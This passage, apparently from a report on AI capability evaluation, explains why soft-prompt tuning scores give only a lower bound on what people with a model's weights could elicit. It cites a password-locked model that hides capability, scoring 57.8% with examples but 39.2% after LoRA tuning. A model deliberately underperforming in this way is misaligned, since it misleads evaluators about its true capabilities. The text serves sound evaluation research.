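Developers can always tune soft prompts on their own models. Outside evaluators can do so if the weights are public, but attackers then have the same access. Otherwise, evaluators need the developer to let them compute gradients or to run the tuning for them. If people can use a model only through text, a soft-prompt score mostly indicates what an employee or someone who stole the weights could get the model to do, or what anyone could if the weights were later released.

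A soft prompt can achieve more than a user who can only write text prompts, because its vectors need not correspond to any words and tuning can draw on far more examples than fit in a written prompt. Even if a text prompt with the same effect exists, the user would still have to find it.

### Lower and upper bounds

It is tempting to treat a soft-prompt score as an upper bound on what text users can do. For prompts of equal length in the same position, there is a sound argument behind this. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector, and tuning could in principle choose exactly those vectors. Therefore

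best score with n text tokens ≤ best score with n soft vectors

But the evaluator does not know the best score with n soft vectors, only the score of the prompt that tuning found:

score found by tuning ≤ best score with n soft vectors

These inequalities do not determine whether the score found by tuning is higher or lower than the best score with text. Suppose the best ten-vector prompt would score 80%, but tuning finds one that scores 62%. The best ten-word prompt might score 55% or 75%. The argument also does not cover much longer text prompts, letting the model reason at length, or repeated attempts.

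A soft-prompt score is a lower bound on what someone with the weights and similar data could achieve, apart from sampling error in the test. Tuning the weights or finding a better prefix might raise the score. Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound, but the score alone cannot provide one. For that, the evaluator also needs reasons to think that the people of concern have less skill, data or computing power than the evaluator, and a margin for what the evaluation may have missed.

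The password-locked base model shows how wrong the bound can be without such an argument. It scored 57.8% when prompted with five solved examples, which any user could type, but only 39.2% after LoRA tuning. An evaluator who used only LoRA and reported that score as the most that text users could achieve would have underestimated the maximum by more than 18 points.
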